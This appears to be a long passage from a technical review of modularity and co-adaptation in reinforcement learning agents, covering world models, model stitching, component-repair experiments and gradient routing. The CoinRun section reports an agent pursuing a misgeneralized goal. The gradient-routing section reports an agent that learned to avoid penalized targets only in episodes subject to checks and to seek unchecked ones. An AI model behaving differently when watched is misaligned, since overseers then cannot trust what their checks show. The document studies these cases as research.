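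*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) instead groups states by reward and gives each group its own reward head. When the agent detects an unexpected reward in a group, it deletes that group's old records and retrains its reward head, keeping the rest of the world model frozen. In PlaNet, Dreamer and neural Dyna agents, this method adapted faster than local forgetting. It suits LoCA particularly well because LoCA's rewards fall into three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else.

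This repair is also a freezing experiment, because the encoder and dynamics model stayed fixed after the reward changed. The agent still found good behaviour for the new reward, so in these small environments its knowledge of dynamics was separable enough from the old reward to reuse.

### Wrong goal or wrong belief?

An agent that still heads for T1 after the reward there is cut seems to be competently pursuing the wrong goal. Sarsa did this in the gridworld because its values outside the zone were out of date. DreamerV2 with a full buffer stayed at the worse target in Phase 3, even after much longer training, and its reward head predicted the wrong reward for T1. The corridor robot behaves the same way with correct rewards and a policy-bound dynamics model. The gridworld agent that updated only its current state looked incompetent, although its world model was sound.

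Failing the LoCA test doesn't show that a world model and a value function have co-adapted either. PlaNet failed the test, and it has no value function. DreamerV2 adapted after the handling of old data in its replay buffer was improved, with no change to its networks or gradient paths. The buffer also supplies the starting states for Dreamer's imagined trajectories, so the change may have helped the actor and critic directly as well as through the reward head. The policy-bound model is the only one of the four failure modes in which the dynamics model itself depends on the agent's earlier objective.

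Passing the test is also limited evidence, because it shows only that the dynamics model can support one other reward function. The test would reveal a hidden error only if that error affected the choice between T1 and T2 or the route to T2.

### Evidence from newer agents

There don't seem to be any published LoCA results for TD-MPC2 or for an agent identified as DreamerV3. A review from October 2026, *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* by Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, still relies on the 2022 results. It concludes that learning a model and planning with it don't guarantee that an agent can revise outdated predictions while keeping valid ones.

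The closest test of DreamerV3 is in Nijjer's *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026). Nijjer trained it on four small grid tasks in sequence and kept all its past experience. By the end, it scored only 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 on the second task in three training runs, below the pass mark of 0.6. The actor had lost the behaviour for that task, although the reward head still distinguished its successful steps from unrewarded ones as well as it had originally, and the critic's values for old tasks remained high.

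Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the actor, without new real experience. Dreamer's usual learning procedure didn't reliably restore the skill in any of the three runs. Training the actor to imitate the best quarter of its imagined attempts, as scored by the frozen reward and value heads, restored it in all three. The frozen components therefore contained enough information to restore the skill, but the usual actor training didn't use it reliably.

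Freezing the actor didn't protect it either. In a two-task test, its score on the first task fell to between 0 and 0.07 because the latent space changed as the world model kept training. The reward head and critic adapted to that change because they were also training. The tasks were small, and their rewards never changed. In a LoCA test, the full buffer that preserved the reward head here would also preserve the outdated reward at T1.

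## Swapping one part: true next states, refitted heads and stitched networks

Nijjer restored a lost skill by retraining an actor with the other parts of the agent frozen, but a retrained part can learn the other parts' errors. Replacing a part's output with the correct one avoids this problem because it requires no further training.

### True next states for a language agent

In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this swap in a language model that plays ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. The agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so its critic estimates the probability of success.

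At every step, the policy sampled four candidate actions. The researchers executed each distinct candidate for one step in a copy of the game, and the critic scored the resulting states. The agent took the action with the highest score. In another version, a world model predicted the text that would follow each candidate, and the critic scored the predictions instead. The policy and critic stayed fixed throughout, and every version played the same 274 games.

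| How the agent chose its action | Success |
|---|---|
| One sample from the policy | 54.4% |
| Majority vote among four samples | 56.9% |
| Critic's score, next states from an untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Critic's score, next states from the trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic's score, true next states | 70.4% |

The agent did 4.0 points better, or about 11 games, with the true next states than with the trained world model's predictions. That gap is the part of the loss due to the world model, given this policy and this critic. If the critic had scored states at random, the gap would have been zero however bad the predictions were, because the agent couldn't have benefited from the true next states.

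The real critic was useful but unreliable. Gao and colleagues tested it by playing on three times from each of several candidates to estimate how often each led to success. The critic correctly ranked 57% of the 195 pairs whose estimates differed. It correctly ranked 71% of pairs in the quarter it scored furthest apart, and 11 of the 12 pairs in which one candidate always succeeded and the other never did. A better critic could make more use of the true next states, which might widen the gap without any change in the world model.

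Even with true next states, the agent failed in 29.6% of games. These failures reflect both the critic's errors and cases in which none of the four candidates was good. Separating the two would require the opposite swap, replacing the critic's scores with true success probabilities.

### What the four points contain

The whole gap could come from an outdated list of available actions rather than from wrong predictions. The critic's input includes this list, which was up to date in the true next states but came from before the step in the predicted ones. When Gao and colleagues combined the true observation with the old list, success fell to 65.3%, slightly below the result with predictions.

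The true next state also contains information that no world model could have. For example, executing "open the cabinet" in a copy of the game reveals the cabinet's contents before the agent has chosen to open it. When the researchers removed newly revealed objects from the true observations, success dropped to 59.1%. The world model exactly predicted 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects.

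Two features of the set-up probably made the world model look good. Its training data included 48,000 transitions, 44% of them from candidates that the policy had not chosen, which gave the model the coverage of untaken actions that MuZero lacks. The critic had learned from real states, separately from the world model, so the two had no compensating errors for the swap to disturb.

Gao and colleagues' full training method, WM-PPO, removes that separation by using the average score of the predicted next states as an extra training target for the critic. The world model's errors can therefore affect the critic's values. The method raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 63.5% to 87.5%. Repeating the swap on an agent trained this way would test co-adaptation better than the original diagnostic did.

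### True endpoints for a robot arm

Li and colleagues made a similar swap with a simulated robot arm that has to put a mug on a plate. They prepared 50 scenes with 50 candidate action sequences each. A world model predicted the latent state at the end of each sequence, and the robot executed the sequence whose predicted endpoint was closest to the encoded picture of the goal. The researchers then replaced the predicted endpoints with encodings of the real ones, keeping the encoder and the scoring rule the same.

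| World model | Success with predicted endpoints | Success with true endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| SMWM | 32.7% | 50.0% |
| LeWM | 23.3% | 44.7% |

Random choice would succeed in 26% of scenes, so using this scoring rule on LeWM's predictions was no better than chance. Prediction errors lowered LeWM's success rate by 21.4 points and the normalizing flow's by 8.0. But every scene contained at least one successful sequence, so perfect choices would have scored 100%, and even the best model fell 46 points short of that with true endpoints.

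The scoring rule and the encoder account for this remainder. A sequence can put the mug on the plate but end with the arm far from its position in the goal picture, and the rule then gives it a poor score. Improving only the dynamics model could not get past 54%, unless the model's errors happened to compensate for the rule's.

### New heads on a frozen world model

A head can also be the part that changes. In the Boxing experiment, Li and colleagues fitted new reward and termination heads to three of their frozen world models, whereas DreamerV3's standard design trains such heads together with the world model. The three included the normalizing flow, which was the best model in that comparison, and LeWM, which was the worst. Fitting the heads afterwards is evidently no great handicap if the world model is good, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the heads because the world models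 differ too.

A cleaner case comes from the same paper's tests on Flappy Bird, in which a bird must flap through gaps between pipes. The world model learned only to predict images, without any rewards. After freezing it, the researchers fitted one head to predict reward and another to predict the probability of a fatal collision. A planner then scored sequences of 40 actions with

$$J=\sum_{k=1}^{40}S_k\,(1+q_k),\qquad S_k=\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)$$

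Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability of dying at step $i$, $S_k$ is the resulting probability of surviving through step $k$, and $q_k$ is the predicted reward, limited to between 0 and 1. The normalizing flow passed 100 pipes, the test's limit, in all ten games. With the same kind of heads, two comparison models that predict a single next latent state never passed more than one pipe.

In one collision, for example, the heads predicted death from the real frame just before impact with probability 0.99 for the normalizing flow and 1.00 for both comparison models. After six imagined steps leading to the same collision, the probability was still 0.97 for the flow but only 0.07 and 0.05 for the comparison models. The planner multiplies the weight of later steps by one minus this probability, so they keep 3% of their weight at 0.97 and 93% at 0.07. With the comparison models, the planner would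 therefore rate a fatal sequence almost as highly as a safe one.

Li and colleagues conclude that the comparison models lost the information during the imagined steps. The information could also have survived in a form that the heads couldn't decode, since the heads had trained only on features computed from real frames. Singh's results make this plausible, because training on imagined states as well removed most of the extra error in that experiment.

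### Present but unused

A refitted head that works well shows that the frozen model's output contains the information the head needs, but not that the original agent used that information. In Flappy Bird, for example, there was no original agent, and the model's output contained information about collisions before anything had been trained to use it.

The same is true of the vacuum cleaner with the hidden error. Its refitted head could learn to use the second latent number, $y$, so the encoder must already have recorded $y$, but none of the robot's choices with its original head depended on $y$. To find out whether an agent uses a piece of information, an engineer has to change that information inside the original agent and check whether its choices change.

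A large head may also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the frozen features. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found an extreme case in which retraining all the upper layers of an image classifier could give similar results whether the lower layers were trained or random. Fitting the same head to an untrained world model is therefore a useful control. The untrained model in the ALFWorld table is a similar control, and it achieved about half of the trained model's gain over majority vote.

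### Joining halves of different networks

Exchanging parts between two training runs requires correcting for coordinate freedom. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced a method for this, now known as model stitching. They took the lower layers of one image classifier and the upper layers of another, froze both, and trained only a linear map between them, which they called a stitching layer.

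Without an adapter, the combined network misclassified more than 99% of images. With an adapter, the error was 43% for networks joined after the first layer, the same as for the original network. It was 46% for those joined after the second, third or fourth layer and 50% for those joined after the fifth. When the lower layers came from a network trained to recognise places instead of objects, the error for networks joined after the fifth layer rose to 65%.

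Bansal and colleagues turned the procedure into a measure, the stitching penalty:

$$\min_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\;L\big(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le\ell}\big)-L(A)$$

$B_{\le\ell}$ stands for the layers of network $B$ up to layer $\ell$, $A_{>\ell}$ for the layers of network $A$ above it, and $s$ for an adapter from a simple family $\mathcal{S}$, such as linear maps. $L$ is the error on the task. A penalty near zero means $B$'s lower layers can replace $A$'s. For networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points. The penalty could be negative when $B$ was trained on more data than $A$, because $B$'s lower layers then improved the weaker network.

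*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) proposes an alternative that needs no adapter between the two networks. Both networks encode a shared set of reference examples, called anchors, and describe every other input by how similar it is to each anchor:

$$r(x)=\big(\cos(z_x,z_{a_1}),\dots,\cos(z_x,z_{a_K})\big)$$

Here $z_x$ is the latent state for input $x$, $z_{a_1},\dots,z_{a_K}$ are the latent states of the $K$ anchors, and $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two latent states. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling the latent space leaves these angles unchanged, so two networks whose latent spaces differ only in these ways produce the same $r(x)$.

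Other changes of coordinates alter the angles. The cosine between $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ is 0.71, but if one network doubles the first coordinate, the cosine becomes 0.89. The method therefore removes only part of the coordinate freedom.

### Encoders and controllers from different driving agents

In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) applied relative representations to reinforcement learning. Their agents drive a car around a track seen from above. They split each agent into an encoder and a controller, which chooses actions from the encoder's output, and trained the controllers on relative representations from the start.

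Each encoder update shifts the anchors' latent states, so the controller has to learn from moving reference points. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) also stresses this difficulty. R3L reduces the shift by averaging the anchors' new latent states with their old ones.

The group's next method, SAPS, works with ordinary agents after training. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) collect pairs of images that show the same situation in two versions of the game, for example with green and with red grass. They then fit an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) from one encoder's output to the other's, without using the reward.

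The table gives average scores for encoders trained on green grass and joined to controllers from other runs. The last column gives scores for ordinary agents trained as a whole on green grass and the same task.

| Controller's training | No adapter | R3L | SAPS | Whole agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green grass, standard task | 175 | 781 | 822 | 829 |
| Blue grass, standard task | $-4$ | 794 | 829 | 829 |
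| Green grass, controls in a different order | 106 | 781 | 846 | 879 |
| Green grass, slow driving | 148 | 268 | 764 | 996 |

The top row is the clearest evidence of coordinate freedom in real agents. The encoder and controller came from agents trained on the same game, but without an adapter they scored 175 together. An affine map restored nearly the whole score, so any adaptation between these encoders and controllers must have been mostly a matter of coordinates that an affine map can translate.

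At least part of the weak result for slow driving has a different cause. R3L had already harmed its agents during training, since they scored only 624 on that task before anyone exchanged their parts. SAPS scored much higher there on average, but its scores varied widely between combinations.

SAPS worked badly in LunarLander, the spacecraft game. Whole agents scored 221, while combined ones scored 19 with the map and $-413$ without it. Yet the map had made the two encoders' outputs very similar, with average cosines between 0.92 and 0.99 across the two games. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that small mismatches are enough to cause a crash. So an average similarity close to 1 doesn't guarantee that a controller will work with a new encoder.

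None of these agents has a dynamics model, so the results concern only the boundary between encoder and policy. An engineer could fit the same kind of map between two Dreamer agents to swap their value heads.

### The adapter dilemma

Without an adapter, sound parts will fail when swapped in, as happened with the driving agents. But an adapter trained on the task may correct a real error in a faulty part, making the part look sound.

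In the example of the two vacuum cleaners, the second robot has a flawless encoder that maps B to 0 and C to 2, twice the scale of the first robot's encoder. An engineer attaches the first robot's faulty head, $6-4x$, to the second robot to test whether the head is good.

| Adapter | Value of B (truth: 5) | Value of C (truth: 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | $-2$ |
| Fitted so that matching places coincide: halve the input | 6 | 2 |
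| Trained on the true values: $0.25+0.375$ times the input | 5 | 2 |

Without an adapter, the head looks worse than it is. Halving the input converts the coordinates and leaves the head's real error of 1 gram at B visible. The adapter trained on values gets both places right, but only by sending B to 0.25 instead of 0. The first robot's dynamics model hid the head's error with the same shift, so the adapter now compensates for that error as the dynamics model did.

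Restricting the adapter to a linear map doesn't prevent this, since the faulty adapter here only multiplies and shifts. Whether it happens depends on the adapter's training target. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes direct matching, which fits the adapter to the receiving network's internal activity, from task loss matching, which trains it on the combined network's final output.

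Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared direct matching with task loss matching on image classifiers. Their simplest test joined a network to itself and asked which of its layers best replaced a given layer, which should always be that same layer. Direct matching identified the correct layer every time, but task loss matching did so in only 64% of cases for one type of network and 24% for another. Balogh and Jelasity attribute the failures to adapters that produce activity unlike anything the upper layers normally receive, but that still leads to correct classifications. The value of 0.25 for B is a small example of such activity, since the encoder never produces it for either place.

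Linear adapters can do much more than correct a small error. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained a network on plain patches of colour, then used a linear adapter to join its lower layers to the upper layers of a network that recognised handwritten digits. After they trained the adapter on the colour patches, the combined network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, although its input never contained a digit. They also joined a digit network to itself and trained the adapter to shift every answer by one, so that an image of a 7 was classified as an 8. This also worked, especially in the later layers.

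Smith and colleagues think such adapters succeed because the lower layers separate their inputs into distinct clusters, which a linear map can assign to any of the upper layers' categories. By the same logic, an adapter trained on reward could map rug fringe to the part of the latent space that represented dust when the value head was trained. Good performance would then be weak evidence of what either part had learned before.

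Direct matching also has a weakness, because it treats every difference in the latent state as equally important, including those the receiving part ignores. If a head depends only on $x$, a limited adapter may sacrifice accuracy in $x$ to get $y$ right, which makes a sound head look faulty. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) therefore proposes a compromise that trains the adapter to reproduce the receiving network's internal activity from the join up to its second-to-last layer. Differences that these layers ignore then count for less, but the adapter can't succeed just by producing the correct final answer.

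SAPS fits its map by direct matching, without reward information, so the map had no signal from which to learn to repair a mismatch between the parts. Its success in the driving game is therefore stronger evidence that the parts were compatible than the success of a stitched classifier with a task-trained adapter would be. Its failure in LunarLander is harder to interpret, because the parts may have been incompatible or the map may have been too simple or inaccurate.

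### One language model for both jobs

Some agents offer no boundary at which to swap anything. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, train a single language model to choose actions and to predict the text that follows them. Their method, PaW, adds a prediction loss to the usual reinforcement learning loss, and both update the same weights:

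$$L=L_{\text{policy}}+\lambda L_{\text{prediction}},\qquad \lambda=1-\frac{\text{average return}}{\text{maximum return}}$$

The average covers a group of attempts at one task. A group's predictions get a weight of 0.75 if its average is a quarter of the maximum reward, and zero if every attempt succeeds. The reward therefore affects which parts of the environment the model learns to predict, separately from any effect through the shared parameters.

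PaW raised average success on ALFWorld from 70.0% to 77.9% with a model of 1.5 billion weights and a standard training algorithm. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, success rose from 60.6% to 68.6%. The gains were smaller for a model of 7 billion weights, at 3.0 and 4.0 percentage points.

These gains show that learning to predict improved the policy, but not that the policy uses predictions when it acts. The trained model outputs an action without first predicting what will follow, so there is no predicted state to replace with the true one. Prediction and policy also share the same weights, so freezing the weights for one would freeze the other. Gao and colleagues could make their swap because they gave the policy, critic and world model separate sets of added weights on top of the same language model.

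An engineer could still look for directions in PaW's internal activity that serve only one of the two jobs, as Saha and colleagues did in recurrent networks. The engineer would then have to find the boundary between the jobs by experiment, and there might not be one.

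## From CoinRun to perception pipelines: which part to blame for a failure

An engineer who can't swap an agent's modules can still inspect them. The value head seems the obvious one to inspect to learn what the agent pursues, because it scores how good each situation is. Langosco and colleagues inspected the value head of an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game whose character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

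### A critic that disagrees with its actor

In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. They recorded the critic's output for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. An engineer looking only at the critic would conclude that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

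Langosco and colleagues tested that account by making the end wall permeable. If the agent's goal had been to be at the wall, it should have stopped there or turned back after passing through. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, so the actor had learned something closer to "move right", even though the critic's values were highest just before the wall.

The mismatch can arise because this agent doesn't use its critic when it acts. It was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the critic only helps to train the actor, by providing an estimate to compare each action's outcome with. Deleting the critic after training wouldn't change the agent's moves. In TD-MPC2, by contrast, the value head scores every plan, so inspecting it would reveal more about the agent's choices. The critic is also trained to predict reward, and in the training levels the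 wall did predict the coin. Moving right brought the character closer to both, so the actor and critic could be expected to agree until the character went somewhere it couldn't reach in any training level.

The actor and critic are separate networks that receive the same latent state from a shared encoder, so their disagreement must arise in what each computes from that state. This agent has no learned world model that predicts the next state, so its failure can't be a case of a world model and a value function adapting to each other. CoinRun shows only that two networks trained together on the same latent state can still come to depend on different features of it.

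### Repairs that make the whole worse

A more direct way to find the part at fault is to repair one part and see how the whole system's output changes. Nushi and colleagues did this with the image-captioning program mentioned earlier. Its designers had trained its three parts separately. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in a picture, a language model composes 500 candidate captions from the list without access to the picture, and a reranker picks the caption that fits the picture best. Paid online workers corrected the output of each part for 1,000 pictures, and the rest of the program ran on the corrected output. Workers then judged the resulting captions.

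| Repair | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector: objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector: activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector: objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

Most repairs helped. Repairing the detector, the language model and the reranker separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, a total of 27.5. Repairing all three together gained 29.1, so the interaction was only 1.6 points. Averaged over many pictures, the blame for this system's errors can be divided almost entirely among the individual parts. Repairing the reranker helped most, although the designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more.

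Correcting the activities was the exception, with a loss of 0.7 points. That is seven captions in a thousand and could be chance, but individual captions show how such losses arise. The language model sometimes failed to fit a correct verb into a sensible sentence and wrote phrases like "a woman holding an office". For another picture, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the language model treated a teddy bear wearing glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person.

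Nushi and colleagues call this non-monotonic error, meaning that improving one component can make the whole system perform worse. They distinguish it from component entanglement, in which several components contribute to one mistake. In one example of entanglement, a caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector had listed the blender with a low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence.

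Nobody retrained the later parts of the captioning program after a repair. Retraining would solve the problem for the vacuum cleaner, whose head learns the correct function once the dynamics are right, but Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail* that it doesn't always work. They studied a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. One model compares pictures from two cameras and estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the pictures. The system turns the disparities into a three-dimensional cloud of points, which other models use to detect cars and pedestrians.

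Wu and colleagues changed the disparity model's training loss, which lowered its average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. After they retrained the detectors on its output, the average precision of one car detector fell from 39.91 to 38.75. With perfect disparities, it was 68.06.

Depth is inversely proportional to disparity, so the same error in disparity causes a much larger error in depth for distant objects. Suppose depth in metres is 100 divided by disparity. A car 5 metres away has a disparity of 20, and a car 50 metres away has a disparity of 2. If the model underestimates both disparities by 0.5, it places the near car at 5.1 metres and the far one at 67. The new loss made the disparity model more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were.

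The pedestrian test included only people within 20 metres, where the disparity estimates had improved. One pedestrian detector's score nevertheless dropped from 34.42 to 27.64. Its training data included distant pedestrians, whose point clouds had probably become noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new disparity model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20.

To tell such cases apart, they split the final error into three parts. Let $v$ be the earlier model, $w$ the later one, $L$ the average final loss and $L^*$ the lowest loss possible. Let $w^\dagger$ be the best conceivable later model for the output of $v$, and $w^\dagger_{\mathcal H}$ the best one that the chosen type of network can represent. Then

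$$L(w,v)-L^*=\underbrace{L(w^\dagger,v)-L^*}_{\text{upstream}}+\underbrace{L(w^\dagger_{\mathcal H},v)-L(w^\dagger,v)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{L(w,v)-L(w^\dagger_{\mathcal H},v)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

The upstream error grows when the earlier model loses information that the task needs, which probably explains the result for cars. The approximation error grows when the later network is too simple to use the improved output, and the estimation error grows when it has too little data to learn how. Wu and colleagues attribute the result for pedestrians to either approximation or estimation error. If a third model combines the outputs of two earlier ones, there is also a compatibility error, because the best version of one earlier model depends on the other. In an example Wu and colleagues constructed, the errors of two classifiers cancel, and improving one classifier makes the combined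 result worse even after retraining.

No errors flowed back from later parts to earlier ones in either of these systems, so parts can become entangled without any shared gradients.

### Which arrows a stop-gradient removes

In an agent that learns from its own experience, the parts form a loop:

$$\text{data}\rightarrow\text{encoder}\rightarrow\text{dynamics model}\rightarrow\text{heads}\rightarrow\text{policy}\rightarrow\text{data}$$

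An arrow means a change in one part affects the next. Joint training adds arrows in the opposite direction, because errors in the heads also change the dynamics model and encoder. The table shows how a stop-gradient in front of the value head affects each kind of influence.

| Influence | How it works | With the stop-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Value head on dynamics model and encoder | Gradients of value errors | Removed |
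| Reward head on dynamics model and encoder | Gradients of reward errors | Remains |
| Encoder on dynamics model | Supplies its inputs and targets | Remains |
| Dynamics model on value head | Supplies predicted states to learn from | Remains |
| Value head on policy | Scores actions or plans | Remains |
| Policy on data | Determines what the agent observes | Remains |
| Data on encoder, dynamics model and heads | Supplies the training examples | Remains |

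The one-number agent shows how the dynamics model influences the value head. If $m$ is stuck at 2.3 instead of 2, a value head behind a stop-gradient settles at $w=8/2.3\approx3.48$ instead of 4. The value head can still affect the dynamics model through the policy and the data, as probably happened in DIAMOND.

### What causes an output now, and what caused it in training

An engineer who asks which part is to blame for a failure may want to know which weights produce the wrong output now, or which training signal gave those weights their values. Swapping modules addresses the first question, but answering the second requires repeating the training with one signal changed.

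In CoinRun, the encoder and actor weights now send the character through the wall. The critic has no present influence, but its estimates helped shape the actor. The training levels are another past cause, because the coin was always at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by retraining the agent with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in only 2% of levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. The experiment identifies a cause in the training data but does not trace it to particular weights.

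The distinction matters for repairs because an agent that keeps learning can undo them. After its single joint training step, the one-number agent had $m=2.3$ and $w=3.2$. Suppose an engineer resets $m$ to its correct value of 2. The output is then 6.4 instead of 8, and the next joint step moves $m$ to about 2.26. The reset corrects the weight in the dynamics model but leaves the error in the value head that made that weight wrong.

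### Learning rules that change one decision at a time

Could a learning rule correct one part without disturbing the others? Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, give a formal condition. Their modules are the functions that score individual actions, rather than a world model and a value head. If $\delta_t$ is the update from the decision at step $t$, $x$ is the record of the episode and $f$ stands for the current functions, the condition is

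$$I(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T\mid x,f)\overset{+}{=}0$$

$I$ is algorithmic mutual information, which measures how much knowing one update shortens the description of another. The plus sign means "up to a constant". Given the episode and the current functions, one update must therefore contain no further information about another.

No program can compute $I$ in general, so Chang and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption, one can check the condition without any training by inspecting a diagram of the learning rule. The rule fails the condition if two of its updates depend on the same intermediate quantity.

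| Learning rule | Shared quantity | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO | The sum that makes the action probabilities add up to 1 | No |
| Temporal-difference learning over several steps | A sum of estimated returns from different steps | No |
| Temporal-difference learning over one step | None, unless two states in the episode lead to the same next state | Yes |

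Even with one-step learning, the functions must have separate weights from the start. Q-learning and Sarsa meet this requirement when they store their values in a table, but deep Q-networks don't because they score all actions with one neural network.

Chang and colleagues tested the idea on small tasks in which an agent had learned a correct sequence of decisions and then had to change just one of those decisions. They compared PPO, a version of PPO with a separate network for each action, and a one-step method that meets the condition. When only the last of three decisions had to change, the one-step method adapted 13.9 times as efficiently as PPO. The PPO version with separate networks first unlearned the two correct decisions and then had to relearn them.

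In another test, agents learned a second task and then returned to the first. The one-step method relearned the first task more than ten times as efficiently as PPO, but so did the PPO version with separate networks. Separate weights alone, without independent updates, seem to have prevented most of the forgetting in this test.

The condition can be extended to a world model and a value head, although Chang and colleagues don't do so. In the one-number agent, the slopes of $-6$ for $m$ and $-4$ for $w$ are both multiples of the same output error, $-2$, so joint training doesn't meet the condition. A stop-gradient and a separate loss for the dynamics model would remove this shared error. But the condition covers only a single update. Chang and colleagues note that functions become dependent over many updates even when the learning rule meets the condition, and they expect a learner's parts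 to come to work together.

### Measuring the mismatch before repairing it

Engineers may be able to make a useful choice about which component to retrain even when the components aren't completely independent. *AdaWM* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adapts a simulated driving agent to new tasks by updating either its dynamics model or its policy at each step, depending on which seems to be causing more of the trouble.

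They begin with an upper limit on how much performance can drop in the new task. The limit increases with the mismatch $\mathcal{E}_P$ between the dynamics model and the new environment, and with the mismatch $\mathcal{E}_\pi$ between the old policy and the best policy for the new task. Both are total variation distances, which run from 0 for identical probability distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Comparing the two contributions gives a rule. The agent updates its dynamics model if

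$$\mathcal{E}_P\ \ge\ C_1\,\mathcal{E}_\pi-C_2,\qquad C_1=\frac{2r_{\max}(1-\gamma^K)}{\gamma-\gamma^2}+2$$

and otherwise updates its policy. Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $K$ is the number of steps the agent looks ahead, and $C_2$ depends on the model's largest prediction error.

In the paper's opening example, an agent trained to turn right at a junction has to learn to turn left in similar traffic. Performance dropped at first under every update strategy, but updating only the dynamics model restored it much faster than updating only the policy or alternating between the two. The paper attributes this to other vehicles approaching differently during a left turn, which made the old predictions the main obstacle. It also reports that its full method improved success rates and safety margins on several driving tasks.

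The left-turn example is good evidence that assigning blame can be useful in practice, because it compares the repairs directly. The rule for assigning blame is less secure, because it compares terms in a worst-case bound, and the larger term needn't cause more of the actual loss. The rule also depends on the units of reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, $K=15$ and a largest reward of 1, $C_1$ is about 30. Halving the unit of reward makes the largest reward 2 and $C_1$ about 59, which can shift the blame from the dynamics model to the policy even though the agent hasn't changed.

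In practice, Wang and colleagues use a simpler threshold and estimate both mismatches from how often the agent visits different situations. Those frequencies depend on both the environment's dynamics and the policy, so the two estimates aren't independent. The method also compares a dynamics model with a policy and doesn't separately test whether the value estimates are wrong.

### Training parts to stay apart

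Instead of untangling modules after training, designers can try to control what each one learns. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this with stop-gradients that depend on the training example. If $a$ is the output of a layer and $\mu$ is a list of ones and zeros chosen for that example, the layer passes on

$$\mu\odot a+(1-\mu)\odot\mathrm{sg}(a)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The result always equals $a$, so the network computes the same output as before. But gradients pass back only through the entries where $\mu$ is 1, so the example trains only the part of the network that the designer has chosen for it.

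Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half, with a penalty that favoured small values. They then trained new decoders on each half. A decoder trained on the half meant for 5 to 9 could reconstruct those digits, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. A network trained without routing on only five of the digits could also reconstruct the other five well, so such a clean split doesn't arise by default.

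Cloud and colleagues also trained an agent in a small grid with two kinds of target, diamonds and ghosts. The designer wanted it to seek only diamonds but could check in only some episodes which target it had reached. In the checked episodes, reaching a diamond trained one module and reaching a ghost trained another. After training, they steered the agent with the diamond module alone. With checks on 5% of targets, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many checks. An agent trained in the ordinary way, with a penalty for ghosts in checked episodes, learned to avoid ghosts that were subject to checks and to seek nearby ones that weren't.

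Controlling gradients doesn't stop co-adaptation, however, because the network still combines the parts' outputs. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two parts, and the target is 8. If one part learns from other data and outputs 3, training moves the other part's output to 5. Removing the first part then leaves an output of 5 instead of 8, even though neither part's gradients ever changed the other.

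Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found this effect in language models. Texts that appeared repeatedly in the training data updated only certain neurons, and all other texts updated only the rest. Removing the neurons reserved for repeated texts made the model worse at predicting new text, even though only repeated texts had updated them, and the damage grew as training went on. Ghosal and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple linear network.

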